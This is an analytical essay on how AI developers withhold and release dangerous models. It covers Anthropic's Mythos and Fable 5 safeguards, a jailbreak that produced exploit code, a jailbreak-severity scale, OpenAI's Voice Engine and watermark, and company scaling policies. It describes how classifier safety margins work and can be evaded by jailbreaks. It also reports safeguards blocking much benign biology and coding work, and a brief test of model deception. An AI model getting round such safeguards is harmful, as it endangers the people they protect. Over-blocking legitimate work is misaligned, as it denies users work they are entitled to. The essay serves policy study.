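Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because AI could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". In a few weeks, the company used the model to find thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. Another was in a line of FFmpeg, a widely used video program, that automated tests had run five million times. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance.

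The restriction gave defenders time to repair their software before attackers got similar tools, and it gave Anthropic time to build safeguards. Anthropic said that before a wider release it needed to make progress on safeguards that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs", and it planned to try them first on a less dangerous model from its Opus line. It set no condition about how much software defenders had to repair before that release.

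About 50 organisations got access through Project Glasswing. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use and promised to publish its findings within 90 days. It warned that other developers would soon have similar capabilities. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, raised the possibility that the real risks already existed. If so, withholding one model gives defenders less time than it appears to, though even a few months help if they have thousands of flaws to repair.

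### From "yet to develop" to "robust enough"

By 2 June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many in industries the first group had hardly covered, such as power, water and healthcare. It estimated that for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. The bottleneck was now verifying, reporting and repairing flaws rather than finding them.

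Anthropic also said it was working to release Mythos-level capabilities to everyone, but needed "highly robust safeguards" to do so. It said it had "yet to develop" these and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had done so either. CyberScoop reported that the company would therefore not release models of this class to the public. A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and declared its safeguards "now robust enough for a general release".

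Anthropic had been working on those safeguards for longer than seven days. It had doubled the number of researchers and engineers on them in the month before launch, and testers had been attacking them for weeks. The company seems to have lowered the precision it required. On 2 June it had described the challenge as making safeguards "both strong and precise enough", because the same skills serve attackers and defenders. The safeguards it launched favoured strength and also blocked a good deal of harmless work. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that some benign requests might be blocked at first, but that the company wanted to make the model available safely "as soon as we could".

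This was a reasonable tradeoff, since a needless block inconveniences a user, while a missed attack could do far more harm to other people. But a reader of the 2 June post would have expected a longer wait, because Anthropic had not said it would accept safeguards that were strong but imprecise. At launch, Anthropic also described its April condition as stricter than it had been. It wrote that it had hoped to release such capabilities once its safeguards were "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse", but in April it had asked only for progress.

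### How the safeguards work

Anthropic gave Glasswing partners the model as Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and gave it to everyone else as Fable 5. Classifiers check each Fable 5 request for signs of cybersecurity work, biology or chemistry, and distillation. If a classifier detects one of these, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Because the user still gets a competent answer, a mistaken block does less damage than a refusal would, so Anthropic can block more requests.

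It used this by giving the classifiers what it calls a safety margin. Suppose a classifier rates every request from 0 for harmless to 100 for dangerous, and requests become dangerous at 60. If the classifier blocks everything above 60, a jailbreak that makes a request look 15 points safer will let through requests with a true rating of up to 75, some of which are dangerous. If it blocks everything above 40, the same jailbreak lets through nothing above 55, so the attacker gets only harmless answers. But honest users then can't get an answer from Fable 5 to anything rated between 40 and 60.

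For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin larger than in any earlier launch. The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but a biologist could hardly use the model for work, while someone planning a holiday would never have noticed them.

After the launch, Anthropic published the four categories that its cybersecurity classifiers try to tell apart:

- **Prohibited use** covers work that helps attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a water system. The classifiers should block all of it.
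- **High-risk dual use** is work that security professionals do every day but that looks just like an attack, such as breaking into a client's network to test it. The classifiers should block this too.
- **Low-risk dual use** includes finding flaws that other tools can already find. Much of it falls inside the safety margin, so the classifiers block a large part of it.
- **Benign use** includes debugging and repairing known flaws. Any block here is a mistake.

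Anthropic said it would block the high-risk category until it had "better controls to limit access to known good actors". This is in effect a release condition based on the user's identity. Improving the model would not satisfy it, because a legitimate security test and a criminal break-in can involve identical requests.

Classifiers check each exchange as it happens, so they can miss an attack spread over many requests. Anthropic therefore began keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, and said it would use the data only for safety. It acknowledged that this was a real drawback with customers.

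For some requests about developing AI models, Anthropic also reduced Fable 5's effectiveness without telling the user or switching models, according to a passage that Willison (2026) quoted on his weblog. The company estimated that this safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison believed it was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions. Even rare interventions like these make a released model harder to check, since an outside tester who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model is weak or the developer has weakened it.

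### What the launch tests showed

Anthropic's evidence for release was almost entirely about the safeguards. The model had not become less dangerous, since Mythos 5 was about as capable as Mythos Preview or somewhat more so, and Fable 5 was Mythos 5 with blocks. As with clozapine, access widened because other precautions seemed good enough.

Anthropic paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks, and in more than 1,000 hours they found no universal one. An external partner sent Fable 5 single requests for help with cyberattacks, some disguised with one of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none. In tests of hacking skill, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress, although nobody in those tests was trying to evade them. Anthropic's system card, a technical report on the model, includes further tests. Its alignment assessment found that Mythos 5 deceived people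 or cooperated with misuse about as rarely as Opus 4.8 did. That is reassuring about the model's own conduct but provides little evidence of what a determined attacker could get from it.

The most worrying result came from the British government's AI Security Institute, whose testers made progress towards a universal jailbreak within a brief initial period. Criminals and foreign intelligence services can take as long as they like, so partial success by experts in a short time is stronger evidence than many hours of failure by people of unknown skill.

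Anthropic released the model anyway because its goal was to make the remaining jailbreaks so slow and costly to build that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them widely. This is a sensible goal for a model that stays on the company's servers. But outsiders could not judge from the launch post whether Anthropic had reached it, because the post omitted how long a skilled team takes to build a universal jailbreak and how quickly the company would notice one in use.

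Fable 5 also launched with a much broader block than Anthropic's earlier one, which had covered only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer sure that the narrow block was enough. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. They outperformed specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. Doctors use this virus to deliver gene therapies, but the same skill could help somebody design a dangerous virus.

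### The order of 12 June

The government's order against foreign users arrived on Fable 5's fourth day and covered even Anthropic's foreign staff. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised companies to consider whether they needed ways to check their users' nationality.

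By Anthropic's account, the security concern was the Amazon researchers' bypass. The model had identified flaws for them and, in one case, written code that showed how to exploit one. There is a fair case for acting on such a report. Anthropic had warned in April that the consequences could be severe if these capabilities spread, and it said at launch that it expected motivated attackers to try to get past its safeguards. When a bypass turns up within days, nobody can know at first whether it defeats one safeguard or all of them. A short suspension while experts find out does much less harm than a wave of attacks on hospitals or banks would.

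Anthropic replied that a narrow potential jailbreak was no reason to recall a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. It thought applying this standard to every company would essentially halt all new releases. The standard would be unworkable as a permanent rule, because every safeguard in the industry is open to narrow jailbreaks, but it is easier to defend as a reason to pause and investigate. Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted a process set out in law that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic reported no expiry date for the order, although even emergency orders under US drug law have one.

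Anthropic's main argument was that weaker models could do the same work. It reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. All eight models it tried on the exploit, including its own small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The Kimi result is a particular problem for an export control, because a foreign national whom the order shut out of Fable 5 could have got the same help from a Chinese model.

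The comparison shows that the answers in the report were unremarkable, but it is less informative about the bypass. The demonstration that Anthropic reviewed on 12 June involved minor, already known flaws, so it could not have shown whether the technique would also unlock the discovery of new and difficult ones. A better test would be to use the technique on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic stated that the technique exposed no abilities unique to such models, but it did not describe a test of that kind.

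The bypass also can't explain why the order covered Mythos 5. That model's cybersecurity safeguards were already lifted, so its users didn't need a jailbreak. If the government was worried about foreign access to the model's full abilities, restricting Mythos 5 makes sense regardless of what Amazon found. In that case, though, evidence about Fable 5's safeguards could address only part of the concern.

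### How the government relaxed the order

On 26 June, the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, so the version with fewer safeguards returned before Fable 5, which had more. This order made sense for officials concerned about who was using the model, because they could name the organisations in advance but not Fable 5's users. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

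Anthropic's new classifier blocked the reported technique "in over 99% of cases". *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also highlighted this figure. An attacker who can keep trying might still get through. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Anthropic says that in the few cases that get through, the model's information is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure covers only the technique in the report, not variations on it.

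Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's summary is accurate, it raises a question about the order, because the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards Fable 5 had when the government restricted it.

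The new classifier closed a gap that Anthropic considered close to harmless, but it also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, which made the model less useful. The safety margin makes this likely to happen again. Each time someone reports a minor bypass, a company under pressure can respond by blocking more, and the users who lose out have less influence than a government.

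Anthropic also made four commitments, which built on its work with officials around an executive order of 2 June:

- It will give government partners early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
- It will tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the safeguards it builds in response.
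- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will help to develop a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

These rules give the government more information and more time. They do not require Anthropic to wait for a good result, and they do not specify what result would be good enough. The company did say lawmakers should turn such rules into regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

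### A scale for jailbreaks

Much of the June dispute was about how serious one jailbreak was, and the two sides had no common way to measure it. Anthropic began drafting a shared standard for measuring severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, compares the draft to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software.

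The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale that Anthropic published after Fable 5's return has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A scorer rates the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the results. The last column here shows how the axes apply to the June bypass, based on Anthropic's description.

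| Axis | What earns a high score | The June bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It takes even experts well beyond the tools they already have | None, if the comparison with weaker models is right |
| Breadth | It works for many kinds of target and attack | Low; it found several flaws but unlocked one kind of task |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs little effort or skill with AI to turn it into an attack | Uncertain; the method seems simple, but it produced exploit code for only one flaw |
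| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | Low at first; higher once Anthropic had described it in outline |

Anthropic and the government disagree over the score for capability gain. A jailbreak that scores zero there is rated CJS-0, regardless of the other three axes. Anthropic's evidence would therefore put the bypass that led to an 18-day suspension at the bottom of the scale. But a scorer who thought the technique might work on harder flaws, and gave it even one point for capability gain, would have to count the other axes too.

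That is useful because both sides know from it which test to run. It would be more useful if the scale also determined what happens next. For the most severe class of jailbreak, Anthropic promises to start preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity. But it doesn't specify the level at which a developer should delay a release or withdraw a model, or the level below which a government should leave the model alone. Until somebody adds those thresholds, the two sides could agree on a score and still disagree about whether to switch the model off.

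The draft has one good protection against developers scoring themselves too leniently. Scorers may raise the final level if they think the sum understates the danger, but they may never lower it. A developer can still score the individual axes too leniently.

Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Assuming no other tool could find the flaw just before then, a jailbreak that led a model to find it would have been severe. A jailbreak that leads a model to do the same thing today scores zero, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

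The scale therefore has the same weakness as any measure of marginal risk. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. If one of them released such a model without adequate safeguards, a jailbreak that unlocked the same abilities in Fable 5 would score zero, even if attacks had become common.

### More users, fewer blocks

From August, Anthropic gradually loosened the safeguards, and the first big change was in biology. Fable 5 had launched with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. On 7 August, the company introduced a retrained classifier that sent about 85% fewer biology-related requests to a weaker model. Staff had rewritten the rules that the classifier learns from, consulted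 experts and produced new training data to match.

Fable 5 could now explain a patient's lab results or help a student with biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still went to another model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "generally trigger" on harmful requests and on research that could be used for good or harm, but the announcement gave no figures. Outsiders could see how much more the model would answer, but couldn't tell whether the classifier had become easier to bypass.

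Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code through a product called Claude Security. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, and a person must approve each repair. Customers can't give the model their own instructions, such as a request to write an exploit. They therefore get the results of the capability, while Anthropic still withholds the capability itself. This works as long as customers scan only code they own, because an attacker could exploit a list of unrepaired flaws in someone else's program.

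Around the start of September, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 replaced the June models. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that the public version could now look for software flaws, though it still could not write exploits for them. In the company's coding tool, the cybersecurity safeguards triggered about 60% less often per session than before. The ability to find flaws had been half of the reason for withholding Mythos Preview in April, and within about five months that ability was largely open to the public. Anthropic had argued in July that finding and responsibly disclosing flaws helps defenders more than attackers, a long-standing view among security experts that was just as true in April.

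The evidence for this step came from Anthropic's own tests, two outside organisations and automated attacks by the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic reported that it had "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak". In June it had said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. The two statements are hard to compare, and the newer one may be weaker. If "critical" means the top level of the draft scale, the newer statement would still be true if Anthropic had found a jailbreak at the next level down, "high".

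Access to Mythos itself widened more slowly. When Fable 5 launched, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic to let them use Mythos Preview, and the company had no timeline for a formal application process, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). OpenAI was already vetting security researchers for access to its own less restricted models. Anthropic's process arrived on 6 October. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1 and later models. A summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), gives the details:

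| Tier | Who can have it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individual researchers | Monitoring networks, responding to attacks, analysing malicious software |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Testing defences by simulating attacks |
| Specialized Access | Existing Glasswing members moved here | Securing the most critical software |

Higher tiers have fewer blocks but stricter checks on identity and security. Everyone in the programme must let Anthropic retain their data. Members of the lowest tier have until 15 December to adopt phishing-resistant logins and stop using API keys, the passwords programs use to connect to the model.

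These requirements are the closest thing to release criteria in the Mythos case. Applicants can read them in advance, and an auditor could check whether a company had met the deadline for its logins. But they apply to the user, and Anthropic still decides whom to accept. A similar programme for the life sciences, which Anthropic developed with the US government, enrolled its first participants around the time of Fable 5.1. On 9 November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the same arrangement for the company's next models: one underlying system, with strong safeguards for the public and fewer for people Anthropic has vetted.

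Defenders had still not caught up by October. On 8 October Anthropic (2026) launched a further programme to protect power grids, water systems and open-source software. It said that Glasswing's partners had found many flaws but conceded that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". One purpose of the April restriction was to give defenders a head start. If Anthropic had made a sufficient reduction in risk a condition of release, Fable 5 would still have been withheld in October. A longer wait would probably not have been wise, since rivals were perhaps months behind and repairs were going slowly. But Anthropic never explained publicly how it weighed the unfinished repairs when it decided to release the model.

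### Reported misuse

In September, Anthropic published case studies of people who had tried to use its models for harm between December 2025 and August 2026, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Only one case, which involved distillation, used Fable or a Mythos-class model. Martin (2026) reported in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that the other offenders, who used weaker models, included a group linked to Russia that targeted more than 20 government, intelligence, diplomatic and defence organisations.

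This is mildly good news for the June release. But Fable 5 had been public for only about two months of that period, and Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new. Martin points out that Anthropic gave no overall figures for the misuse it detects, so nobody outside the company can work out a rate or compare one model with another. The cases also leave out any attacks that Anthropic failed to notice.

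The distillation case deserves more attention than a single exception usually would, because a competitor may release the resulting model without safeguards, and Anthropic could not switch that model off.

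## Why were some withheld AI systems never released?

Anthropic released a public model as strong as Mythos nine weeks after it withheld Mythos Preview. OpenAI built Voice Engine, which copies a person's voice from a 15-second recording, in late 2022, but four years later the general public still can't copy a voice with it. Meta and Microsoft also held back voice models without giving a release date, and OpenAI held back a finished tool for detecting text written by ChatGPT.

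### Voice Engine before and after the preview

OpenAI sold Voice Engine while withholding one of its capabilities, as Anthropic later did with Fable 5. People were using the model well before they had heard of it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), it powered ChatGPT's voice feature from September 2023 and a text-to-speech service for developers from that November. Professional actors recorded the 15-second samples used for the service's six preset voices.

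OpenAI also planned to start selling voice copying to developers on 7 March 2024 under the name Custom Voices, according to BGR's *ChatGPT delayed a feature that people shouldn’t be allowed to use anyway* (2025), citing TechCrunch. OpenAI had already set prices, and the first 100 developers were to be people whose apps had a "social benefit" or used the technology responsibly. The company postponed the launch and on 29 March announced a preview for a few partners instead, with no way for anyone else to sign up.

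OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) describes the terms for partners, who needed the original speaker's explicit consent, had to tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated, and could not let individual users create their own voices. Doctors at one partner, a hospital group, used a video from a school project to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost fluent speech to a brain tumour.

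OpenAI thought any broad release of such technology should come with two safeguards: a check that the original speaker is knowingly contributing their voice, and a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent people. It also encouraged the rest of society to take steps such as:

1. phasing out voice authentication for bank accounts and other sensitive information
2. exploring policies to protect people's voices from misuse in AI
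3. educating the public about what AI can do, including deceptive content
4. speeding up work on ways to trace where audio and video come from

OpenAI did not promise, in March or in its June follow-up, to release voice copying once these things had happened. Both times it left open whether it would ever deploy the technology widely.

### What became of the four steps

Many banks still accept a customer's voice as proof of identity, although the weakness was publicly known a year before the preview. In February 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox got into his own Lloyds Bank account with a copy of his voice made on a free ElevenLabs service (Biometric Update, *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account*). In July 2025 Sam Altman told a Federal Reserve conference that AI had "fully defeated" voiceprints and that it was crazy for financial institutions to accept them (Transaction Intelligence,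 *The Wake-up Call*, 2025). In March 2026 Shearman still described voice authentication as widely deployed in finance and public services (*When Voice Is No Longer Proof*, 2026).

Some institutions were even adding voice authentication. Piedmont Advantage Credit Union, in the United States, announced in *PACU to Implement Voice ID Authentication Soon!* that members could identify themselves by voice from the beginning of 2026. Amazon set 20 May 2026 as the end of its voice authentication service for call centres, but it recommended another supplier so that customers could keep using voice authentication, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop*. Wells Fargo told KQED that it always pairs a voiceprint with other checks, which makes a copied voice less useful to a thief but does not phase out voice authentication.

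Even if every bank dropped voiceprints, fraudsters could still impersonate people in other ways. *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* (McConvey, 2026) reports that thieves used AI impersonation to take €95 million from the bank Fideuram.

OpenAI asked only that somebody explore policies to protect people's voices, and lawmakers had already done so. Tennessee's governor signed a law against unauthorised AI imitation of people's voices eight days before the preview. If OpenAI meant that the policies should provide adequate protection, it is less clear whether that condition has been met. Jakimenko (2026), in *New anti-deepfake rules ignore a key risk AI creates for banks*, argues that the European Union's AI Act is seriously deficient because it lacks rules on identity verification.

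OpenAI named no survey or level of awareness that would show the public had learned enough about AI, so nobody could say when it had. It set a more definite goal for tracing audio, which was that people should always know whether they are dealing with a person or an AI. But that goal cannot be met while fraudsters can choose tools that leave no watermark.

### Voice copying arrives for some customers

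OpenAI began offering custom voices to "eligible customers" on 15 December 2025, according to its *Changelog*. In *Updates for developers building with voice*, Salama (2025) presented this as broader access for companies that want their own brand voice, limited to eligible customers to ensure safe use. The post doesn't mention Voice Engine or the four steps. But OpenAI had picked the same name for Voice Engine's launch 21 months earlier, and the capability is the same, even if newer models now provide it.

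As of late October 2026, OpenAI requires two recordings from a customer who wants to copy a voice. In one, the speaker reads a fixed sentence consenting to the copy. The other is a sample of up to 60 seconds, and the two voices must match. An organisation can make at most 20 such voices. OpenAI also lets any API customer create a voice from a written description, without a recording, but forbids requests to imitate a named person. Members of the public still can't copy a voice through OpenAI.

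The consent recording implements one of the safeguards OpenAI proposed in 2024. OpenAI's guide to custom voices doesn't mention the other safeguard, the no-go list, and gives no figure for how often the consent check fails. Somebody could fake the recording with another company's voice-copying tool, because the sentence is public. Much of the protection must therefore come from deciding which customers are eligible, but the guide doesn't list the requirements and refers applicants to the sales team.

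The check also seems to exclude people who have already lost their speech, even though they have some of the best reasons to copy a voice. The patient whose voice the doctors restored from a school video probably could not have read a consent sentence in that voice. OpenAI may make exceptions, but the rule as written works much better for a company hiring an actor than for these patients.

OpenAI may retire Voice Engine before the public can use it to copy a voice. On 6 January 2027, the company will shut down tts-1 and tts-1-hd, the text-to-speech models that Voice Engine appears to have powered.

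### Voicebox, VALL-E 2 and the alternatives

In June 2023, Meta announced Voicebox, a model that could imitate a speaking style from two seconds of audio. Meta published a research paper, samples and a description of a classifier that recognised Voicebox's output, but withheld the model and its code because of the risk of misuse. It named no condition for releasing them.

Microsoft's VALL-E 2, from 2024, matched human speech on two standard research tests when copying a voice from a short clip. Microsoft called it purely a research project and had no plans to put it in a product or open it to the public. The company said real-world use would require a procedure for confirming that the speaker approves and a detector for synthetic speech. A developer can build both itself, whereas OpenAI could not make banks change their security. But Microsoft did not commit to releasing VALL-E 2 once it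 had these safeguards.

Microsoft already sold a voice-copying service, called personal voice, to approved business customers who supplied a recorded statement of consent, so it was not withholding voice copying itself. It has since released another speech model, described in Microsoft's *MAI-Voice-1*, which comes with a library of licensed voices.

Anyone determined to copy a voice had many other options. Fortune (2024) reported that start-ups were already selling the technology when OpenAI announced its preview. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now lets people create up to 30 custom voices free. In 2023 the start-up Coqui published the weights of XTTS, which needs about six seconds of audio to copy a voice. Coqui closed early the next year, but people who had downloaded the model could keep using it. Meta had withheld its Voicebox model but published much of what others needed to build a similar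 one. In 2024 researchers in China published F5-TTS, an open model trained on a task that the Voicebox paper had described.

Voice Engine would therefore probably have added little marginal risk from skilled fraudsters in March 2024. But BGR worried about criminals and also about ordinary people, who might copy a friend's voice for fun if ChatGPT offered the feature. This is a fair objection to comparing only what tools can do, because adding a capability to a product that hundreds of millions of people already use can increase harm even when the technology is old.

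### The text watermark

OpenAI's text watermark is a different case, since it is a safeguard. Releasing it would have helped teachers and others recognise text from ChatGPT.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, described one way to build such a watermark in 2022. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, p, and normally picks one at random in proportion. With the watermark, a secret key assigns each word a number, r, between 0 and 1, and the system picks the word with the highest value of

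r^(1/p)

Suppose "blue" has a probability of 0.8 and "grey" 0.2, and the key assigns them r values of 0.5 and 0.9. Blue scores 0.5^(1/0.8), or about 0.42, and grey scores 0.9^(1/0.2), or about 0.59, so the system writes "grey". Over many different values of r, it still picks blue 80% of the time, so readers notice nothing. But the chosen words tend to have high values of r, which someone with the key can average over a long passage. The average is about 0.5 for ordinary text and higher for watermarked text.

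The *Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2024 that OpenAI's detection tool had been ready for about a year and was 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had written enough of the text. This figure may not be directly comparable to the accuracy OpenAI had wanted from a GPT-2 detector, but the tool was at least close to that standard, and OpenAI still withheld it.

That month, OpenAI gave two reasons for withholding the tool: people could remove the watermark by translating the text or having another model reword it, and the tool could stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in English as a second language. The newspaper reported that OpenAI also considered a survey in which nearly a third of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if OpenAI watermarked its text and a rival did not.

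OpenAI's concern that watermarking could stigmatize non-native speakers is a good reason for caution, because a teacher may treat any sign of AI as cheating. The ease of removing the watermark is a weaker reason, since many students would not bother. Google had already begun watermarking text from its Gemini app, and in October 2024 it published its method. In a test on about 20 million responses, it found no drop in user ratings. The commercial case for waiting is weaker because at least one large rival had already adopted watermarking, though this doesn't settle the concern about stigma.

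### Which explanations fit?

Factors outside OpenAI's control, such as banks' security, may partly explain Voice Engine's delay, but OpenAI's conduct suggests they aren't the full explanation. It let selected customers copy voices in December 2025, when banks were still using voiceprints, so it can't have required banks to abandon them before every release. Banks' use of voiceprints may still be part of the reason OpenAI excluded the public. The other steps were vague, which explains why outsiders couldn't predict a release, but OpenAI was free to go ahead without them.

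A lack of commercial interest is also a poor explanation for OpenAI's decision. OpenAI had a launch date and prices in 2024, and in September 2026 *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* advertised custom voices as a feature of the company's new voice model. Lack of interest is more plausible for VALL-E 2, because Microsoft had other voice products to sell. Meta said it withheld Voicebox because of misuse, but it published the method, which could fit either a research project with no product behind it or a real fear of what people would do with a finished model. The commercial problem with the watermark was that releasing it might drive customers away.

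Legal exposure may have prolonged the Voice Engine delay but probably didn't start it. In May 2024 the actor Scarlett Johansson objected that a ChatGPT voice called Sky sounded like hers. OpenAI withdrew the voice, though it said another actor had recorded it. The dispute came two months after the company had put off Custom Voices, and is at most circumstantial evidence of why the delay continued. OpenAI's concern about the American election is better documented. The company mentioned the election in its preview, and Fortune's report described robocalls in New Hampshire that had imitated President Biden. But OpenAI didn't offer custom voices to eligible customers until about 13 months after the election.

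Rivals made OpenAI's release less dangerous but also less valuable, so competition could have pushed the company either way. The most likely explanation for OpenAI's decisions is that it wanted to sell voice copying but couldn't reliably tell honest users from dishonest ones among the public. It could vet a limited number of businesses, so it sold to them. This is an inference from the company's actions, and OpenAI hasn't explained its reasoning in these terms.

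### Would a review date or a published test have helped?

When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, it promised to discuss its strategy again in six months. A similar promise for Voice Engine would have led to a review in September 2024. With an election weeks away, OpenAI would probably, and reasonably, have kept the restriction. But it would have had to say what was still needed before release, and by the next review, in March 2025, the election could no longer have been the reason. Because OpenAI set no review date, voice copying stayed restricted by default, as a Schedule I drug does.

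A published test would have changed more. OpenAI could have stated what share of faked recordings its consent check had to reject before release, and how reliably the no-go list had to block imitations of public figures. It could have met both requirements through its own work, and outside testers could have tried to get past the safeguards. Patients and disability groups could also have pointed out early that some people can't record their consent. For the watermark, OpenAI could have published the rate of false accusations it would accept and tested whether non-native speakers were falsely accused more often.

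There is still a good case for leaving the delay open-ended. Voice copying mostly harms people who never agreed to take part, and a deadline can push a company to release a product just because the time for objections has run out. Waiting was also a modest inconvenience for many users, who could go to OpenAI's rivals, and some patients got help through its partners. In March 2024 OpenAI may not have known what would make voice copying safe for everyone, so any precise test might have been a guess.

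That argument justifies keeping the restriction while the danger lasts, but not silence about the reasons, and a review that ends in another refusal puts little burden on a company. The argument is much weaker for the watermark, because while OpenAI waited, teachers had to rely on less accurate detectors, which can wrongly flag the work of students who write in a second language as AI-generated.

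## What release conditions do company frameworks and governments set today?

OpenAI never published criteria for releasing Voice Engine, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have a general policy on dangerous capabilities. These policies deal with severe harms, such as biological weapons, rather than voice cloning. All three companies name capabilities that call for stronger safeguards, but they say much less about what would allow a restricted model to be released. Governments mostly haven't addressed this either.

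### Anthropic's "strong argument"

In 2023, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI. The company has since moved away from fixed requirements. In October 2024 it dropped prespecified tests for dangerous capabilities, because they might miss new risks or be too cautious, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped its commitment to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors did.

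The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It has four thresholds:

- A model could "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage.
- A model could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind.
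- People rely on a model so heavily, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
- A model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or automated research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.

None of the four is about cyberattacks, which were Anthropic's reason for withholding Mythos Preview. The company can assess other threats as well, but it sets no threshold here for releasing a model with dangerous hacking skills.

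For each threshold, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and most of the more demanding conditions are recommendations. For the first threshold, it recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that neither users nor people who steal the weights become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. That probably requires a good case that jailbreaks are hard to sustain. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation continuously, but says of the recommendations in general that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its own plan for the first threshold is to keep protections at least as robust as its current ones, which include classifiers and rewards for people who report jailbreaks.

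Whether an argument is strong is a matter of judgment, and two reviewers could disagree about the same one. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and thinks the best solution is for third parties to judge every frontier developer's arguments, without creating unnecessary work for smaller companies.

Anthropic currently judges its own arguments. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to deploy. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Outside review is required only when the Trust asks for it, or when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits so much that outside researchers couldn't judge its conclusions. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they get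 30 days to comment, so their comments can arrive after the decision. About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but this check doesn't cover the quality of its decisions.

Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days if it concludes that a model it keeps for internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on how it covers unreleased models. The 30-day requirement is only a duty to report, and a model withheld only for its hacking skills would not trigger it. No clause in the company's framework sets out how to lift a restriction on a model it has already withheld.

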